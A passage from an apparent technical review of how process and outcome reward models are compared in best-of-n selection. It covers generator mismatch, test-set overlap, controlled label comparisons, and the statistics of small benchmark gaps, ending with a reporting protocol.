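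In the other study, Agrawal and colleagues tested PRISM, their further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They used solutions from a Qwen model, which they considered familiar to the PRM, and from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which they considered unfamiliar. PRISM beat the original PRM on both sets of solutions, and by more on Llama's. The tests were small and used weighted voting, and this paper also plots the results without listing the numbers.

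Agrawal and colleagues attribute PRISM's larger lead on an unfamiliar generator to its lower rate of accepting wrong steps. But PRISM's extra training data came from PRM800K, so it was also trained on GPT-4's solutions. The greater variety of training solutions could also have produced the larger lead.

A mismatch can do more damage when a PRM guides a search than when it only ranks finished solutions, because a bad choice at an early step affects every later step. Liu and colleagues tested several public PRMs on MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator. Searches with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs did worse than majority voting, while searches with the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs improved as the budget grew. Skywork-PRM-1.5B no longer did well when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the generator, so the ranking of the PRMs partly depended on the generator.

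With the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs, best-of-n usually beat search. Liu and colleagues attribute this to solutions unlike those the PRMs were trained on. But the RLHFlow PRMs and the generator share a base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and that was not enough to make search work. Poor training labels could also explain the PRMs' weakness.

### How filtering changes solution length

Training and test solutions can differ even when the same model writes both. Lee and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for both in 14 subjects. Some of their reward models were generative, meaning they wrote a critique of the solution before giving a verdict. To create training examples, the team had another model, QwQ-32B, write critiques and discarded those that disagreed with the known labels.

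This filter is much stricter for a generative PRM than for a generative ORM. An ORM critique only has to reach the right verdict on the final answer, while a PRM critique has to be right about every step up to the first error. If a PRM critique independently has a 95% chance of matching each step's label, it passes the filter 77% of the time for a correct five-step solution but only 36% of the time for a correct 20-step one. The team kept 171,780 critiques for the ORM and 94,156 for the PRM, and the filter removed mostly long solutions from the PRM's set.

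Lee and colleagues measured the resulting shift with the Wasserstein distance. If $Q(u)$ is the length below which a share u of solutions fall, the distance is

$$W = \int_0^1 \left|Q_{\text{train}}(u) - Q_{\text{test}}(u)\right| du$$

The table shows the distance between the training and test solutions. This distance is the average gap in length when each training solution is paired with the test solution of the same rank in length, from shortest to longest.

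| Domain | All training solutions | After ORM filtering | After PRM filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 subjects | 0.202 | 0.532 | 3.083 |
| Mathematics | 2.760 | 2.430 | 1.600 |

Across the 14 subjects, PRM filtering made the distance between training and test solution lengths about 15 times as large. In the separate mathematics experiment, whose training solutions came from PRM800K, filtering brought the training lengths closer to the test lengths.

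The generative PRM tended to do worse in subjects with a larger shift. The correlation between the distance and the generative PRM's improvement over majority voting at n = 16 was −0.625. For the other three types of reward model, the correlation was weak, between 0.048 and 0.345.

With only 14 subjects, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.625 runs from about −0.87 to −0.14. The cause is also uncertain, because the generative PRM's improvement had almost the same correlation, −0.608, with the average length of solutions in a subject. Long solutions may be harder for the PRM to judge, whatever data it was trained on. Retraining it on critiques with the same mix of lengths as the test would help separate the two explanations.

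### Problems the reward model has already seen

A reward model trained on solutions to a test problem may recognize the right answer without checking how a new solution reached it. PRM800K makes this a serious risk on MATH because Lightman and colleagues, who wanted more problems to label, added 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems to the 7,500 training problems. Snell and colleagues also used the resulting split of 12,000 training problems and 500 test problems.

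The 500 held-out problems, now known as MATH500, are safe for evaluating a reward model trained on PRM800K labels. The model may have learned from solutions to the other 4,500 problems in the full MATH test set. If familiarity adds 5 points on those problems, it adds 4.5 points to the overall score. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the reward model's lead over voting on the 500 problems with its lead on the other 4,500. Lightman and colleagues chose the 500 at random, so a much larger lead on the 4,500 would suggest memorization.

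Holding out these 500 problems removes only the overlap with PRM800K. The problems and their answers are public, so a reward model's base model may have learned from them in earlier training.

Overlap can also distort Monte Carlo labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that both of their labelling generators had already been trained on the GSM8K and MATH training problems, which labelling usually draws on. A completer that has memorized an answer may reach it even after a wrong step, and that step is then labelled correct. The completer would seem stronger during labelling than it is on new problems.

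Training on a wider range of problems makes a reward model less dependent on particular ones. Hou and colleagues used about 11,000 problems from Lightman and colleagues' training set, varying how many problems they included and how many solutions each had. For a training set of a given size, more problems with fewer solutions each gave better best-of-n results than fewer problems with more solutions each. The advantage was larger at n = 64 than at n = 4.

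### Is an unfamiliar generator the fairer test?

Mismatch arguably belongs in the test, because users need reward models that work with new generators. Liu and colleagues point out that training a PRM for every generator costs too much, so people often use one trained on another model's solutions. Hou and colleagues add that a generator drifts away from the reward model's training data during reinforcement learning. If a PRM works only with its labelling generator, a low score with other generators is useful to anyone choosing a PRM.

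A reward model may do poorly with an unfamiliar generator because it relied on cues that no longer accompany right answers, or because the new generator's mistakes are harder to find. A low score alone doesn't identify the cause. Comparing reward models is also an unfair test of their training methods if one was trained on the test generator's solutions and the others were not.

Results from both familiar and unfamiliar generators are therefore useful, and a crossed design can measure the effect of familiarity itself. A team trains one reward model on solutions from generator A and another on solutions from generator B, using the same problems and the same amount of data, and tests both on both generators. If $S_{ij}$ is the best-of-n accuracy of the reward model that learned from generator i on solutions from generator j, the average advantage of familiarity is

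$$\frac{(S_{AA} - S_{BA}) + (S_{BB} - S_{AB})}{2}$$

Each bracket compares two reward models on the same pool of solutions, so the generators' strength and the voting baseline cancel. Suppose the reward model trained on A scores 62% on A's solutions and 70% on B's, while the one trained on B scores 60% and 74%. The brackets are then 62 − 60 = 2 points and 74 − 70 = 4 points, so familiarity adds an average of 3 points. If one reward model is better overall, that difference also cancels, because it raises one bracket and lowers the other by the same amount.

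A team that labelled training solutions from only one generator can still report results on held-out problems for that generator and several others. At least one of the others should have similar single-sample accuracy, so that a drop is less likely to reflect the generator's strength. Reporting majority voting and pass@n for each pool of solutions lets readers compare what share of the gap between them the reward model recovers. Naming the training generator, the completer and the source of the training problems lets readers see which tests resemble the training data.

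## Do process reward models beat outcome reward models once the comparison is controlled?

A PRM and an ORM usually differ in more than the kind of label they were trained on. To show that step labels help selection, a team has to give both reward models the same base model, problems, labelled solutions and tuning, then have them select from the same candidates. Annotation effort is harder to equalize. On problems with known answers, a program can produce outcome labels at almost no cost, while step labels require annotators or a lot of computation. Matching the number of solutions measures what step labels add to a given set. To find out which labels are the better use of a budget, a team has to match the cost instead, which may allow the ORM hundreds of times as many solutions.

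A step label also contains more information than an outcome label. If an annotator marks the first wrong step in a ten-step solution, there are eleven possible labels, one for each step and one for no error, while an outcome label has only two possible values. The two kinds of label are equivalent for a correct solution, so the step label adds only the location of the first error in a faulty one.

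The table shows what the main comparisons matched. In every row, both reward models chose among solutions from the same generator.

| Comparison | Base model | Labelled solutions | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | PRM built on the ORM | Different | Different |
| Lightman and colleagues, large models | Same | Different | Different |
| Lightman and colleagues, small models | Same | Same | Same for one of two ORMs |
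| Lee and colleagues, mathematics classifiers | Same | Same | Same |
| Lee and colleagues, 14-subject classifiers | Same | Same | Different |
| Zhang and colleagues, 72B models | Same size | Different | Different |

### A near tie on grade-school problems

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained an ORM on 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 GSM8K problems, or roughly 680,000 solutions. They had step labels for only 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, so they started the PRM from the finished ORM. The comparison was therefore between an ORM and the same ORM trained further on some step labels.

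Both models then chose among 96 solutions to each problem from a generator trained to imitate human-written solutions. The final answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM, a difference of about nine problems out of 1,319. Among choices with the right answer, annotators found reasoning errors in 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM, a difference of about two solutions in 200. The ORM's rate would be 0.6% if both annotators had to report an error and 8.3% if only one did. The team also used weighted voting, which tends to hide differences between reward models.

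The study's clearer evidence that process feedback reduces reasoning errors comes from training the generator. Of the two generators compared earlier, the one trained on final answers still had a higher reasoning error rate when an ORM chose the solutions (12.4%, against 4.4% for the one trained to imitate human solutions).

The PRM may have added little because the ORM had already learned to check steps. The ORM's predictions after each step agreed with the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since correct early steps don't show whether the solution will fail later. But the pattern was similar for final steps alone. Choosing solutions with the ORM instead of by majority vote also cut reasoning errors among those with right answers from 11.4% to 4.4%, which a model that only recognized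 right answers could not have done. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold in other domains, because wrong reasoning rarely leads to the right answer on problems like these.

### The same solutions with different labels

Lightman and colleagues attributed the near tie to the small number of step labels. Their own large-scale comparison used far more, but its PRM and ORM, both fine-tuned from GPT-4's base model, again learned from different solutions. The ORM trained on 100 random solutions per problem, more than ten times as many as the PRM had, but the PRM's were better chosen. In each round of labelling, the team gave annotators wrong-answer solutions that the current PRM had rated highly, then retrained the PRM on the new labels. In a separate experiment, they estimated that choosing convincing mistakes this way made labelling 2.6 times as efficient.

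"Let's Verify Step by Step" did not train its ORM on PRM800K alone, because so few of the dataset's solutions are right. Adding random solutions to the PRM800K ones did not improve the ORM. The PRM's lead of about 6 points on MATH therefore reflects both the step labels and the choice of solutions. The PRM also led on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, where best-of-100 was right 72.9% of the time with the PRM and 63.8% with the ORM.

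To remove the difference in solutions, the team repeated the comparison with small models, whose pretraining had used about 200 times less computation. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and labelled every set in three ways:

- **Step labels from the large PRM.** A step counted as wrong if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being wrong, and labelling stopped at the first such step.
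- **Outcome labels from the large PRM.** A solution counted as right only if none of its steps crossed that threshold.
- **Outcome labels from the final answer.**

Lightman and colleagues averaged their results over three training runs. At every training set size, the reward model trained on step labels was the best at selecting from 500 candidates. The ORM trained on labels from the large PRM came second, and the ORM trained on final-answer labels came last.

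The gap between the first two reward models is the cleanest evidence for step labels, because the same labeller judged the same solutions and the step labels added only the location of the first error. The gap between the two ORMs is more surprising, because the test grades final answers, which the last-placed ORM had learned to predict. Lightman and colleagues explain that its labels mark a solution as correct even when wrong reasoning happens to reach the right answer. Such reasoning is unlikely to work on new problems.

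This experiment matched the solutions but not the labelling effort. Lightman and colleagues argue that finding the first mistake takes an annotator about as much work as judging the whole solution when there is no easy way to check the answer. MATH does have answers to check, so outcome labels take less work there. Their results also suggest that a small amount of step labelling and a large amount of outcome labelling lead to similar performance, as Uesato and colleagues had found. A team with free outcome labels and a small annotation budget might therefore gain little from a PRM.

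### Four reward models in mathematics and 14 subjects

Lee and colleagues tested whether the advantage of step labels extends beyond mathematics. They trained four kinds of reward model on shared base models. The discriminative ORM and PRM are classifiers, while the generative ORM and PRM write critiques. The discriminative PRM scores a solution by its lowest step score. Each generative score is the average probability of a favourable verdict over 10 or 16 critiques.

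For mathematics, the reward models were trained on PRM800K and chose among 16 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each problem in GSM8K and MATH. The PRM classifier beat the ORM classifier, and the smaller of two ORM classifiers did worse than majority voting. The generative models did better than the classifiers, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM.

This supports step labels less than it seems to. The team trained the ORM classifier only on solutions from PRM800K, which has about six wrong solutions for every right one and which Lightman and colleagues had advised against using to train an ORM. Using the same solutions for both models is not neutral if they were chosen for step labelling. For the generative models, the team balanced the numbers of favourable and unfavourable critiques, and the PRM had no advantage. Balancing may not explain this, but the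 result is a reason not to credit the classifiers' gap entirely to step labels.

The other experiment used MMLU-Pro, with 84,098 training solutions to 5,750 questions in 14 subjects. The outcome labels came from the answer key, and the step labels came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The table shows best-of-16 accuracy in percent on 2,063 test questions. The reward models have 14 billion parameters, and their results are averages over five training runs.

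| Generator | Majority vote | ORM classifier | PRM classifier | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |
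| Average | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 |

The PRM classifier trails the ORM classifier by only 0.2 points on average, and neither leads consistently. The result depends a little on the aggregation rule, since the PRM trails by 0.4 points with the product, 1.1 with the last step and 1.6 with the mean. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the PRM's failure to beat the ORM, because changing its learning rate or the size of its trainable adapter moved its accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by between −1.5 and +0.5 points.

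The generative ORM does best, beating the better classifier by 2.0 to 5.0 points. It also led on GPQA-Diamond's science questions. At n = 16, the generative PRM averages about the same as the two classifiers, trailing both with three generators and beating both with the other two. Lee and colleagues' conclusion that it is not competitive is therefore too harsh for n = 16. It does worse with fewer candidates, trailing the PRM classifier by an average of 1.3 points at n = 4.

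The generative PRM had less training data than the generative ORM because the team's filter removed more of the PRM's critiques. Relaxing the filter raised the share of PRM critiques kept from 28.0% to 45.5%, but the PRM's accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%, compared with 70.0% for the ORM. The number of critiques therefore explains little of the accuracy gap.

Having the reward model write a critique before its verdict made more difference in this study than the choice between outcome and step labels. It also made scoring much slower. The generative ORM took 0.057 seconds per solution, more than 100 times as long as either classifier and nearly twice as long as the generative PRM. A fair test for a user with a fixed compute budget would let the classifiers choose from a larger pool of solutions.

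### Recoveries and noisy labels

Lee and colleagues offer several reasons for the PRMs' weaker results outside mathematics. One is that PRMs misjudge solutions that recover from a mistake. Their evidence is that the PRMs do poorly on the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer.

But some of these solutions do not recover. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day. The solution states that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies six by two and gets the right answer, 12. No later step corrects the false statement, so a PRM would be right to mark it down.

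More evidence would also be needed to explain the contrast between domains by recoveries. The 15.3% comes from mathematics, where the PRM classifier beat the ORM classifier, so recoveries would have to be more common or more harmful in the other subjects. Lee and colleagues did not measure this on MMLU-Pro because a count of recoveries would depend on how reliably the language model labelled the steps.

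Noisy step labels are a more convincing explanation. To test this, the team randomly flipped step labels in PRM800K, varying the share of solutions affected and the chance of flipping each step's label. They measured how well the PRMs judged final answers on GSM8K. The PRM classifier deteriorated sharply, while the generative PRM was more robust.

Small error rates per step add up in labelling, as they do in filtering critiques. When a labeller wrongly faults a sound step, training stops at that step and leaves out all the sound steps after it. Outcome labels from an answer key avoid this problem. Real labelling errors are probably less random than these flips, though, and a reward model may learn a consistent error more easily than noise.

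The team's attempt to improve the real labels is therefore more informative. They replaced about 60% of the MMLU-Pro step labels with labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash. With n = 16 solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the PRM classifier's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, compared with 65.4% for the ORM classifier. This suggests that better labels could put the PRM ahead. But the 1.2-point lead is weak evidence, because there was no such improvement at n = 2 or n = 4 and the same ORM scored 64.9% in the paper's main results.

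### Does the theorem fit the test?

Lee and colleagues also prove that a PRM's error grows with the length of the solution. Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step t is correct if all earlier steps are, and $\hat{u}_t$ the PRM's estimate. The error for one step, on a logarithmic scale, is

$$\delta_t = \log \hat{u}_t - \log u_t$$

If the solution's score is the product of its step scores, its log error is the sum of the step errors. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariances. The team assumes that the step errors have an average variance of at least $\sigma^2$, that errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and that no covariance is below $-\rho$. At most kT pairs of steps are close enough to be correlated, so for a solution with T steps

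$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\Big)^2\right] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

The bound grows in proportion to length when $\sigma^2$ exceeds $2k\rho$. For an ORM, the expected squared log error has an upper limit that does not depend on length. But this follows from assuming that the variance of the ORM's error has such a limit, so the theorem assumes much of the contrast it is meant to explain.

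The proof also requires the product rule, whereas the tests scored each solution by its lowest step. The minimum behaves differently. If no step's log score is off by more than some amount, the lowest log score cannot be off by more than that amount either:

$$\left|\log \min_t \hat{u}_t - \log \min_t u_t\right| \le \max_t |\delta_t|$$

The proof keeps all probabilities away from 0 and 1, so the right-hand side has a fixed upper bound. The error relative to the true minimum therefore cannot keep growing with length.

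Solution length still distorts the score when the minimum step score is used, but less than when the step scores are multiplied. Suppose every step deserves the same score and the errors in the log scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Going from 10 steps to 30 raises the typical error of the log product from $3.2\sigma$ to $5.5\sigma$. The lowest log score is too low by $1.5\sigma$ on average with 10 steps and by $2.0\sigma$ with 30.

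Two of the proof's other assumptions fit the rest of the paper poorly. The proof assumes that a correct final step means all earlier steps were correct, which rules out the recoveries from earlier errors that Lee and colleagues blame elsewhere in the paper. It also treats the generative PRM's score as a product over steps, while the tests used the probability of a favourable final verdict. In addition, best-of-n depends on ranking, so an error that lowers the scores of all solutions to a problem equally doesn't change which one is selected.

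The test results offer limited support for the idea that compounding errors hold PRMs back. PRMs became worse than ORMs at judging final answers as solutions grew longer, but that test used a fixed acceptance threshold, so it did not measure how well the models rank solutions to the same problem. In best-of-16, the PRM classifier's gain over voting had almost no correlation with a subject's average solution length (−0.06). The ORM classifier's correlation was 0.32, but with 14 subjects anything between about −0.53 and 0.53 could easily be chance. Only the generative PRM's gain fell clearly with length. If compounding errors were holding back the PRM classifier, scoring solutions by the minimum of their step scores instead of the product should have helped noticeably, but the average improvement across the five generators was 0.2 points.

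### Large models and newer comparisons

The Qwen team's two 72-billion-parameter reward models also nearly tied in Zhang and colleagues' best-of-8 test with the smaller generator, where the ORM averaged 68.9% and the PRM 69.3%. The ORM did better on four of the seven benchmarks, and the PRM's average lead comes from Minerva Math and MMLU STEM. The ORM came from an earlier project, so the result cannot isolate the effect of step labels.

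The PRM's F1 score for finding errors on ProcessBench was 78.3%, about twice the ORM's. Still, when the ORM scored every partial solution separately, it found errors better than seven of the nine older PRMs in the study. The ORM had learned something about steps from outcome training, as had Uesato and colleagues' ORM.

Comparisons from 2026 give mixed results. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports that on MATH500, OVM, trained on outcome labels, beat the ordinary PRM with all four generators discussed earlier. But CRM, trained on the same human step labels as the ordinary PRM, beat OVM with two of the four. The training method can therefore matter as much as the type of label.

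Other recent results favour process rewards for training a generator. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 33.1% to 63.7% with process rewards and to 53.8% with outcome rewards. A mixture of 10% process and 90% outcome reward reached only 49.3%, less than either alone. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) also found process rewards better for training a data-analysis agent. With outcome rewards alone, the agent's output became less varied and its reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps.

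These gains may not carry over to best-of-n. Rewarding each step during training helps a generator learn which part of an attempt to change, but in best-of-n the reward model only ranks finished candidates.

### When step labels help selection

The evidence for step labels is strongest in mathematics, when the labels are accurate and the PRM and ORM are trained on the same solutions. Lightman and colleagues' small-scale experiment meets these conditions, and its labelling model was trained on about 800,000 human labels. Lee and colleagues found no advantage in 14 subjects when a language model labelled the steps. Label quality could plausibly explain the difference, but the subjects, base models and generators also differed. A direct test would add expert step labels to the same multi-subject solutions and retrain both classifiers.

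Step labels may also help when training data are scarce. When Lee and colleagues trained separate reward models for each subject, the PRM and ORM classifiers both lost a lot of accuracy, the ORM slightly more. The generative models lost much less, so a team with little data might gain more from critiques than from step labels.

The case for outcome labels is strongest where a program can check the answer, because the ORM can then be trained on far more solutions with little labeling effort. Lee and colleagues acknowledged in the first version of their paper that they had tested only such tasks. For open-ended work such as a proof or a legal argument, even an outcome label requires someone to read the solution, and marking the first error may take little extra work. Step labels could be more useful for the same effort there, but best-of-n scored by final answers cannot test this because these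 tasks have no final answer to compare.

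## How large must a difference between reward models be to mean anything?

In many comparisons between PRMs and ORMs, one leads the other by only one or two percentage points. A different set of test problems, or a new pool of candidates for the same problems, could reverse a lead that small. How much the lead means depends on the number of problems and how often one reward model is right where the other is wrong.

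### Noise from problems and from candidates

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise. Data noise comes from testing on one set of problems instead of another equally good set. Prediction noise comes from the randomness in the answers to a fixed problem. Let A be 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, x the problem and ε the random draw, which in best-of-n is the pool of candidates. The two variances then add up to the total:

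$$\text{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A] = \text{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big]$$

When each problem counts as right or wrong, the total is p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. With M independent problems, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{M}}$$

At 85% on 500 problems this is 1.6 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 82% to 88%. Small benchmarks are much worse.

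| Benchmark | Problems | Value of one problem (points) | Accuracy assumed (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 3.3 | 17 | 6.8 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 2.5 | 55 | 7.9 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 42 | 3.0 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 0.2 | 85 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.08 | 97 | 0.5 |

Drawing new candidates for the same problems can noticeably change a score. In one experiment, Rakhsha and colleagues found that best-of-64 was right between 10% and 90% of the time on each of about 175 of 500 problems. Accuracy in that experiment would therefore vary with a standard deviation of at least 0.8 points if the candidate pools were redrawn.

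### Typical published gaps

Zhang and colleagues report averages over seven benchmarks without confidence intervals. Given the sizes of the test sets, each average has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and nearly half of the variance comes from Minerva Math. The seven older PRMs that score between 64.2% and 64.9% are therefore hard to rank. Most of the apparent best-of-8 advantage of Monte Carlo labels over human labels comes from a 4.8-point gap on Minerva Math, which is only 13 problems.

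Small benchmarks can also determine which model has the higher average. *R-PRM* (2025) compares its new PRM with nine others on six benchmarks, using best-of-8. The new PRM averages 49.6% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averages 48.0%. That lead comes from four problems, one on AIME24 and three on AMC23. On the other four benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is ahead by an average of 0.3 points. A plain average over benchmarks gives each AIME24 problem about 17 times the weight of a problem in a 500-problem set.

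Larger gaps can also rest on few problems. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) introduces PRMs that also estimate how far to trust each score. At best-of-16 on problems with images, these beat ordinary PRMs by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on which of four base models was used. Every PRM scored the same candidate pools, but the main results have no confidence intervals or significance tests. The base model that gained most improved by 4.0 points on OlympiadBench. The printed scores imply a test set of 150 problems, so the gain amounts to six problems.

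### The same pool, compared in pairs

If reward models A and B choose from separate pools, one pool may contain a right answer that the other lacks, and the test will count this as a difference between A and B. Giving both models the same pools removes this noise. It also allows a paired comparison, which uses only the problems where one model's pick is right and the other's is wrong.

Suppose that on 500 problems A alone is right on 20 and B alone on 10, a lead of 2 points. If the two were equally good, each of these 30 problems would be like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 30 tosses would split at least this unevenly:

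$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{30}{k}\Big/2^{30} \approx 0.10$$

Suppose reward model A leads B by 2 points because it wins 20 of the 30 problems where only one of them selects a correct answer. Two equally good reward models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten, so the lead is weak evidence that A is better. A would have to win 21 of the 30 to bring p below 0.05. On the same test set, a 2-point lead is stronger evidence when it comes from fewer disagreements.

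| A alone right | B alone right | Lead (points) | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 50 | 2.0 | 0.39 |

With b and c for the first two columns, the standard error of the lead is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{M}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{M}}$$

In the middle row, the standard error of the difference is 1.1 points. It would be 2.3 points if A had scored 85% on one set of 500 problems and B 83% on a different set.

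Most papers publish only accuracies, so readers cannot count the disagreements. Wang's rule of thumb for language models that answer the same questions is that the standard error of the difference between two scores is roughly that of a single score. At 85% on 500 problems, a lead would have to exceed about 3 points to be meaningful. The threshold may be lower for two reward models that share a pool, because they often pick the same answer, but confirming this requires the problem-level results.

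Detecting a small difference between reward models takes a large test set. If two models disagree on 6% of problems, as in the worked example, it takes about 1,200 problems to detect a true 2-point lead four times out of five, and about 4,700 to detect a 1-point lead equally often.

Some recent papers use paired tests. Rakhsha and colleagues report that Majority of the Bests beat best-of-128 by 6.00 points (standard error 0.78) on MATH500 with a Qwen generator and one of two ORMs. Without pairing, the two scores' standard errors would combine to about 1.5 points.

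*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) used exact McNemar tests to evaluate a verifier that checks translations of problems into formal logic. The verifier chose among five candidates in each of 7,200 pools from eight generators. It beat a single sample by 7.0 points and a vote among three samples by 0.6 points, both marked as significant. For individual generators, with about 900 pools each, a 2.1-point lead over the three-sample vote was significant but a 1.2-point lead was not. However, the verifier did slightly worse than a vote among all five candidates, which is a fairer baseline, so its significant lead over the three-sample vote doesn't show that it is better than voting on the same candidates.

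### Problems that are not independent

These formulas treat every result as separate evidence. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured what happens when problems share a source, using GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each grade-school template. With one problem from each of 100 templates, a generator's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The textbook estimate of the inflation is

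$$\sqrt{1 + (V-1)\,\rho}$$

where V is the number of variants per source and ρ the correlation between results from the same source. With V = 10 and ρ = 0.74, the standard error is 2.8 times as large as the usual formula gives. The lead of one reward model over another may vary less by source than a generator's accuracy does, so a team should estimate ρ from the leads themselves. The concern applies to any benchmark of altered problems, such as GSM-Plus, if several versions come from one original.

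Repeated runs on the same problems raise a similar difficulty. Rakhsha and colleagues used 500 problems with four runs each, but their standard errors for single scores match the formula for 2,000 independent results. If the four runs on each problem always agreed, the true standard errors would be twice as large. The 6.00-point gain would still be clear, but their smallest gain over best-of-128 on MATH500, 2.50 ± 0.64, would be borderline.

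### Redrawing subsets from a larger pool

One large pool per problem is enough to estimate the accuracy curve over n, but the spread between redrawn subsets is a poor measure of the curve's uncertainty because the subsets overlap. For the average of k items drawn without replacement from a pool of N with variance σ², *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) derives a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\cdot\frac{N-k}{N-1}$$

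The standard error falls to zero when the subset size k equals the pool size N, since every subset is then the whole pool. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that the standard error shrinks by 5% when the subset is a tenth of the pool and by 29% when it is half.

Best-of-n depends on a maximum, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but the problem is the same. With a pool of 128 and n = 64, half of all subsets contain the pool's top-scored solution and return it, whereas fresh pools of 64 would share no candidates. An error band based on redraws is narrowest at the largest n, where the estimate is least certain. It also leaves out data noise, because every redraw uses the same problems.

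A better method is to use the redraws, or the exact subset formula, only to estimate each reward model's chance of success on each problem. The team then subtracts B's chance from A's on each problem and calculates the standard error from how this difference varies across problems. Each problem has its own independent pool, so the standard error includes both kinds of noise. Resampling whole problems with replacement, known as a paired bootstrap, also gives a standard error that includes both.

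### Ties and answer grading

The tie-breaking rule can change best-of-n accuracy even when the reward model stays the same. Suppose a reward model gives every candidate the same score. If the evaluation code counts a problem as solved whenever any top-scored candidate is right, the reward model reaches pass@n. If the code picks at random among tied candidates, the reward model gets single-sample accuracy. If the code takes the first candidate in the list, the result depends on the list's order.

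Rounding can produce ties even in a good reward model. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so several excellent solutions may get the same score. A fair rule gives partial credit, so if three candidates tie for the top score and two are right, the problem counts as two-thirds solved. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a protocol for choosing training data with reward models, records the number of ties and requires a tie rule that does not use the correct labels.

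Grading errors can favour a reward model over majority voting. Suppose the correct answer is 1/2, and of eight solutions, two end in 1/2, two in 0.5, three in the same wrong answer and one in a different wrong answer. A program that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers splits the correct votes, so the wrong answer wins by three to two. Best-of-n doesn't count votes, so this split cannot hurt it, and the reward model's lead looks larger than it is.

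Some tests use a language model as the grader, and its mistakes may not average out over more problems. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors leave out the variation from the choice of grader and the wording of its prompt. In tests on safety and political ideology, these standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the corrected ones were two to three times as large. The problem should be smaller in mathematics, where grading requires less judgement.

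### More comparisons, more false wins

Three aggregation rules, five values of n, six generators and four benchmarks allow 360 comparisons between the same two reward models. If the two are equally good, a test at the 5% level will still favour a given one about 2.5% of the time. Over 20 independent comparisons, its chance of at least one significant win is

$$1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 40\%$$

Real comparisons share problems and candidates, so the chance is lower than this, but reporting only the best setting still exaggerates the evidence.

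The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists ten McNemar tests on one set of 500 questions, and seven have p below 0.05. Six of them remain significant at the corrected threshold of 0.005, while the seventh has p = 0.017. The correction is stricter than necessary when comparisons overlap. Naming one main comparison before the test avoids most of the problem of multiple comparisons.

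Averaging over all settings makes it harder to pick a favourable one. But the averages in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* cover 30 combinations of generator and n that all use the same 500 problems, so they provide far less evidence than 15,000 separate problems would. Judging a slight lead therefore requires a confidence interval that treats the problem as the unit of sampling.

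### A reporting protocol

Each item in this protocol addresses one of the confounds in best-of-n evaluation.

| What to report | Confound it addresses |
|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy, majority voting and pass@n for every pool | Gains that voting would have delivered without a reward model |
| Recovered share of the headroom | Pools that leave different amounts to gain |
| Several generators, including a strong one | Results that hold only for weak or familiar generators |
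| The full accuracy curve over n | A value of n that happens to favour one reward model |
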